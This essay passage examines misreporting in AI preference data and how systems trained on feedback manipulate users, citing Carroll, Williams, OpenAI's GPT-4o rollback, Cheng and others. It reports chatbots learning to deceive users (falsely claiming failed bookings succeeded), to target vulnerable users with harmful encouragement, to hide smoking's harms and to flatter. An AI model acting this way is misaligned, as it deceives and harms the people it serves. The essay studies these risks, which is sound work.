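If only one person supplies the data and the system serves only that person, they have no one to outvote by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem allows dictatorship, which is unobjectionable in a group of one. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise find that, in their model, the guarantee for a single labeller is as good as the one for ordinary RLHF.

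Pooling is also harmless if everyone wants the same thing. If all five neighbours ranked the ban first, the gate second and the bins third, the Borda count would choose the ban and nobody would have a reason to lie.

A single person can still have reasons to mislead a system. A smoker may hide her cigarettes from a shopping assistant if her insurer can see the data. A shopper may pretend to be less interested in a coat than she is if the shop uses her browsing to set the price. A woman who is trying to quit smoking may tell her assistant that she can't stand cigarettes so that it won't offer her any when she has a craving. In the first two cases, the person's interests conflict with those of whoever uses the data. In the third, what she wants now conflicts with what she expects to want later.

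People misreport because they want the system to do different things, and aggregation matters because it forces people with conflicting aims to share one result. If each neighbour had a personal chatbot, they would have no reason to misreport to it, but they could still disagree about how to use the courtyard they share.

The theorem does not cover vote rigging. A strategyproof rule ensures that each voter does best with an honest ballot, but it doesn't stop someone from casting a thousand ballots. In a random dictatorship, where one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, a company with a thousand accounts has a thousand chances of being drawn.

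### Safety in numbers

A common reply is that misreporting hardly matters in practice, because one person among thousands has almost no influence and can't know how the others will vote. This is partly right. One liar among the five neighbours could only force a tie, and one among five thousand residents would rarely change anything. The liars also needed to know what the others would do, and once the smokers lied in response, everyone got the bins.

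An and Du note that classical results such as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concern the worst case, whatever real data look like. Researchers who train systems to run auctions measure *regret* instead, which is the most a participant could have gained by misreporting. A rule that fails the theorem's strict test might have so little regret on realistic data that nobody would bother to lie. But a program has to search for the best lie to measure regret, and if it searches badly, the rule will look safer than it is.

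The reply is weaker against people who act together, or one person who votes many times. A few hundred votes could change a ranking on Chatbot Arena, even though it had 1.7 million. Not seeing other people's votes also did little to hinder a manipulator. When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 hidden votes, the target model lost only about one place on average.

Some misreporting requires no knowledge of other people, because a labeller who always chooses the shorter answer gains from it whatever anyone else does. Her gain shrinks as more people take part, but exaggerating has no downside for her, so even a tiny gain is a reason to do it.

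Sometimes a small group supplies the data. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, so four people with a shared cause would have made up a tenth of the workforce. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but do not claim that this has happened. Most contractors probably have little reason to try, since they are paid to follow instructions and may never use the product. Participants in an open consultation on how a chatbot should talk about abortion would have more reason to, because the people who care most about the outcome are the most likely to take part.

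## Manipulation by the systems that learn from the data

Even if nobody misreports, the system that learns from the data can change what people do and say next. For example, a video app learns from what people watch and uses this to choose what to show them. Its choices affect what they want to watch tomorrow, and the app learns from that too. *Preference influence* is a change in what people want that a system causes while learning from them. A developer who looks only at the data may think that people are getting more of what they like.

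### When changing a taste pays better than serving it

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the reward function depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both the world and θ, so the person may score the same outcome differently before and after the system influences them.

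Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nina likes documentaries and dislikes angry political clips. An evening of documentaries is worth 6 points to her, and an evening of clips is worth −10. An evening without the app is worth 0, both before and after any change in her taste. One evening of clips changes her taste permanently, so that clips are then worth 10 points and documentaries −8.

| What the app shows for ten evenings | Scored by her taste at the time | Scored by her original taste | Scored by her new taste |
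|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 60 | 60 | −80 |
| Angry clips | 80 | −100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the app adds up Nina's reactions as they come, it scores 80 by changing her taste and only 60 by serving it. The clips lower the app's score by 16 points on the first evening and raise it by 4 on every later one, so they increase the total if the app plans at least six evenings ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on his first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so its total is positive from the third exposure. They prove that in simple cases like Nina's, where a taste can change only once, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the new taste yields more reward per step in the long run.

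The numbers do not show whether the change is bad. The same numbers could describe a smoker, with cigarettes in place of the documentaries and evenings without them in place of the clips. She enjoys her cigarettes and finds the first evening without them miserable, but afterwards she is glad to be free of them and would hate to go back. Yet most people would want an assistant to help her through that first evening. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

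### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users can change.

| Objective | What the app would show Nina | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: her taste at the time scores each evening | Clips | Rewards the app for changing her taste |
| Final reward: the taste she ends up with scores everything | Clips | Ignores all her earlier objections |
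| Initial reward: the taste she began with scores everything | Documentaries | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts: the tastes she would have had without the app do the scoring | Documentaries | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward: her taste must develop as it would have without the app | Documentaries | Rules out welcome influence too |
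| Myopic reward: only the next step counts | Documentaries | Allows any influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward: one "correct" taste scores everything | Whatever that taste favours | Someone has to choose the taste |
| ParetoUD: every taste she could have must find the result at least as good as inaction | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward restricts the app least. The app would show clips even over a single evening, because they change Nina's taste and that evening then scores 10 points by her new taste instead of 6. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it. Training can therefore reward an answer that flatters or misleads its readers into approving of it.

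Under initial reward, the app gains nothing by creating a new taste, but it can still cause one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that scored everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if every day as a poet was worth −10 to him by then. The same can happen with the natural-shifts and privileged objectives.

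Planning only one step ahead prevents influence that takes time to produce results, but it encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks and later reduces trust. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for that reason. No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient "unambiguous desirability". It forbids the clips because they score badly by Nina's original taste. It also forbids the documentaries, which she likes, because they score −80 by a taste she will acquire only if the app shows her clips. Any mixture of the two is also forbidden, since it scores worse than no app by one taste or the other. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so it would often be the recommendation in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the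 rule is very cautious. They doubt that any definition of the best outcome will settle the matter, but they point out that people manage without one when they help friends whose wants are changing.

### Training a chatbot on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on approval leads to manipulation in practice. They took a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in about 128,000 starting situations.

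Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage users to take drugs or commit violence when they wanted that encouragement. It also learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed, because admitting the error earned poor ratings and users could not see what had happened.

In one version, only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. Mixing in safety training made little difference, even when it supplied three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot then tried to talk users out of their trips instead of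 lying to them.

The experiment shows that training can find people who would reward such behaviour, if they exist. It does not show how many real people would, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. In most settings, the chatbot exploited users' existing reactions without changing them. The exception involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned not to mention the harms, and far more users went ahead. This is close to Nina's case, though Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

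### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a pre-release trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show that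 the ratings alone caused the flattery.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if people tire of flattery as they tire of clickbait. But it could make things worse if they come to like flattery, since Nina's app is rewarded for changing her taste only because it counts her reactions over many evenings.

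There is some evidence that people like flattery from chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again. The study had no comparison group that used neither chatbot, so it does not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other chatbot's franker answers. Either way, a developer who trained on these ratings would get a more flattering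 model.

### How much conversations change people's judgements

Some chatbots change people's opinions because someone has instructed them to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5 and a stricter view of acts they had rated below 5. The average rating of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The average rating of the acts it criticised rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Conversations with a neutral chatbot about other acts did not change people's ratings.

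The size of these changes is doubtful. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even without any argument. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. The neutral conversations alone can't rule it out, because the ratings of those acts started at an average of about 5.5 and had little room to move towards the middle. The only evidence that people did not notice the persuasion is indirect, namely that they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

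A chatbot can also shift people's priorities when nobody intends it to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a standard questionnaire, those who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal aims, especially getting ahead, relative to their obligations to others. The shift was small to moderate (0.31 to 0.43 points) and had almost disappeared by the next task.

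Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring messages to individuals or using a larger model, and both made the models' claims less accurate. The experiments measured changes in political opinions, which probably change more easily than values do.

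### An experiment on the labelling loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to testing the whole loop. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on their labels chose it 65 per cent of the time. A new group then labelled faces, and after each answer they saw the program's answer. Their first answers went from 49.9 per cent "sad" before they saw any of the program's answers to 56.3 per cent while they were using it, and to 61.4 per cent by the end. When people learned from other people's labels instead, the bias did not grow.

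The program exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of them "sad", it classified every set as sad. If labels contain no other information, always guessing the more common one matches the most labels. Non-attitudes are nearly random answers, so if they lean slightly one way, a program trained on them may always predict the more common answer and make its users more likely to give it.

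Glickman and Sharot did not train another program on the new group's labels, so they observed only one round of the loop. They also found that an accurate program improved people's judgements. But this experiment had right answers about whether a face was sad, and a developer may have none to check against when the label is "fair" or "cruel". *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an everyday version of the loop, in which an AI system suggests labels for thousands of documents, people correct them, and the resulting labels become training data for later systems.

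### Proposals to govern how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to prevent it. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change that person. For example, the system should not increase the conflict between someone's passing wants and deeper commitments, and the person should be able to endorse the results afterwards. Other limits concern manipulation and whether the person's beliefs stay in line with the evidence.

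This approach would let an assistant help the smoker through her first evening without cigarettes, which ParetoUD might forbid. But the endorsement test relies on people's views as they are at the end, so Nina's approval of the clips would satisfy it. The other limits would have to rule out her case, and someone would have to decide how much inner conflict or regret to allow. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that nobody has yet tested on a real system.

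Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values, updates it gradually, and draws the user towards it. Meanwhile the norms that best suit the society keep changing, and people learn about the changes from experience. If norms change at a steady speed, a single user ends up behind them by

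(α + λ) / (λ × *w*) × the speed of change,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. At the paper's usual settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, users are 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull they would be 20 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in*. It can persist because people keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

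Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistants' pull towards users' past whenever users fall behind, and updating the record faster. This requires a designer to know which norms suit the new conditions, and people who disagree about values will disagree about that too. The researchers say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting a social change can be a moral duty. The lag also follows from their assumption that assistants pull people towards their past, an effect they have not measured.

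In an extension of the model, the developer's principles also draw every user toward them. Distinct groups then grow more alike even if they have little contact with one another, which is relevant to concerns about who controls those principles.

### From controlling labels to controlling values

These findings suggest an argument that connects manipulation with the theory that values are patterns of perception and labelling:

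- A person's values consist in how they see and label cases.
- Developers use a pooled set of labels to steer AI systems.
- Those systems change how people see and label cases.
- Therefore, whoever controls the pool can change people's values, and not merely record them wrongly.

Imagine a village where everyone thinks it cruel to leave a dog chained up without water. The villagers all use one assistant, and a company that sells dog chains controls the labels it learns from and has such dogs labelled as well treated. After years of using the assistant, the villagers call the dogs well treated too and no longer notice the empty bowls. If their values are just the pattern of how they see and label cases, they have stopped valuing the dogs' comfort, and the company's labels are now an accurate record of what they value.

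The claim about what values are matters less here than it seems to, because on any sensible theory people's values can change under the influence of others. But if the claim is true, there is no standard left by which the new labels could be wrong. David Lewis could still call the villagers mistaken if they would mind about the dogs after vividly imagining the thirst.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI systems change how people see and label cases, and the change has to reach people's values. If a villager clicks "well treated" because the assistant suggested it, but still feels uneasy and fills the bowl, only her label has changed. For her value to change, she would have to notice different things, judge new cases differently, and go on doing so without the assistant. The experiments don't show this. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured faded almost at once. Teng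 and colleagues found changes lasting two weeks, but they retested people on the same acts, and the punishments people wanted did not change consistently. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged new faces differently, but they were still using the program at the time. None of these experiments came close to testing years of daily use, which might have much larger effects.

Control of the pool also has limits. A company that writes the labellers' instructions and decides how much each kind of label counts has far more power than a single labeller who misreports. But OpenAI had that power over GPT-4o and still got an effect it did not want. The manipulation would also work only if the villagers had no rival assistant and few neighbours or newspapers that disagreed. The conclusion is plausible for a dominant system that people use for a long time, but too strong as a claim about everyone who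 controls a dataset.

### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Schools and newspapers also shape how people label things, as do the adults who teach a four-year-old the word "cruel". If the argument shows only that such influence is possible, it is correct but not especially alarming, because the same is true of all these sources. It can't show that the influence is wrong without also condemning every kind of upbringing. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, from moral education to campaigns against smoking.

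An AI system differs from a newspaper partly in degree. Everyone can read the same newspaper and criticise it, but a chatbot's conversations are private, and it can treat 2 per cent of its users differently from the rest. The system also learns from the people it has changed. Schools do not usually choose their lessons by how much pupils enjoyed the last ones. If one did, and its pupils came to love easy lessons, their enthusiasm would look like proof that the lessons were good. A newspaper that picks its headlines by counting clicks has the same problem.

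It is harder to say which influence counts as manipulation. Lying usually does, but a system can manipulate people without lying, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it left out the harms of smoking. Telling people what is happening is not enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A better test is whether people would keep a preference after learning where it came from, but this fails if the system has also changed the standards by which they judge.

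It is more useful to ask whether the influence depends on good reasons or only on the reaction it gets. A doctor tells a smoker to quit because smoking is dangerous, and would stop saying so if the evidence changed. A chatbot trained on approval may praise a business plan because praise earns good ratings, and would praise a terrible plan just as warmly. This counts as manipulation even if nobody intended it, and it can be tested by giving the chatbot both good and bad plans. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test using posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

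By this standard, influence can be strong and lasting without being manipulative. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short AI conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. If the conversations worked by giving accurate evidence, they were persuasion. The chain company could also argue openly that guard dogs are better off chained, and the villagers could argue back. The company manipulates the villagers if it chooses labels to sell chains, regardless of the effect on the dogs. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found is not clearly persuasion or manipulation, because nobody gave a reason for putting personal aims first or tried to cause the shift. Developers may still want to prevent it.

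A developer could detect such changes by comparing users' labels with those of people who have never used the system. But non-users are becoming harder to find (Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week), and they may differ from users in other ways.
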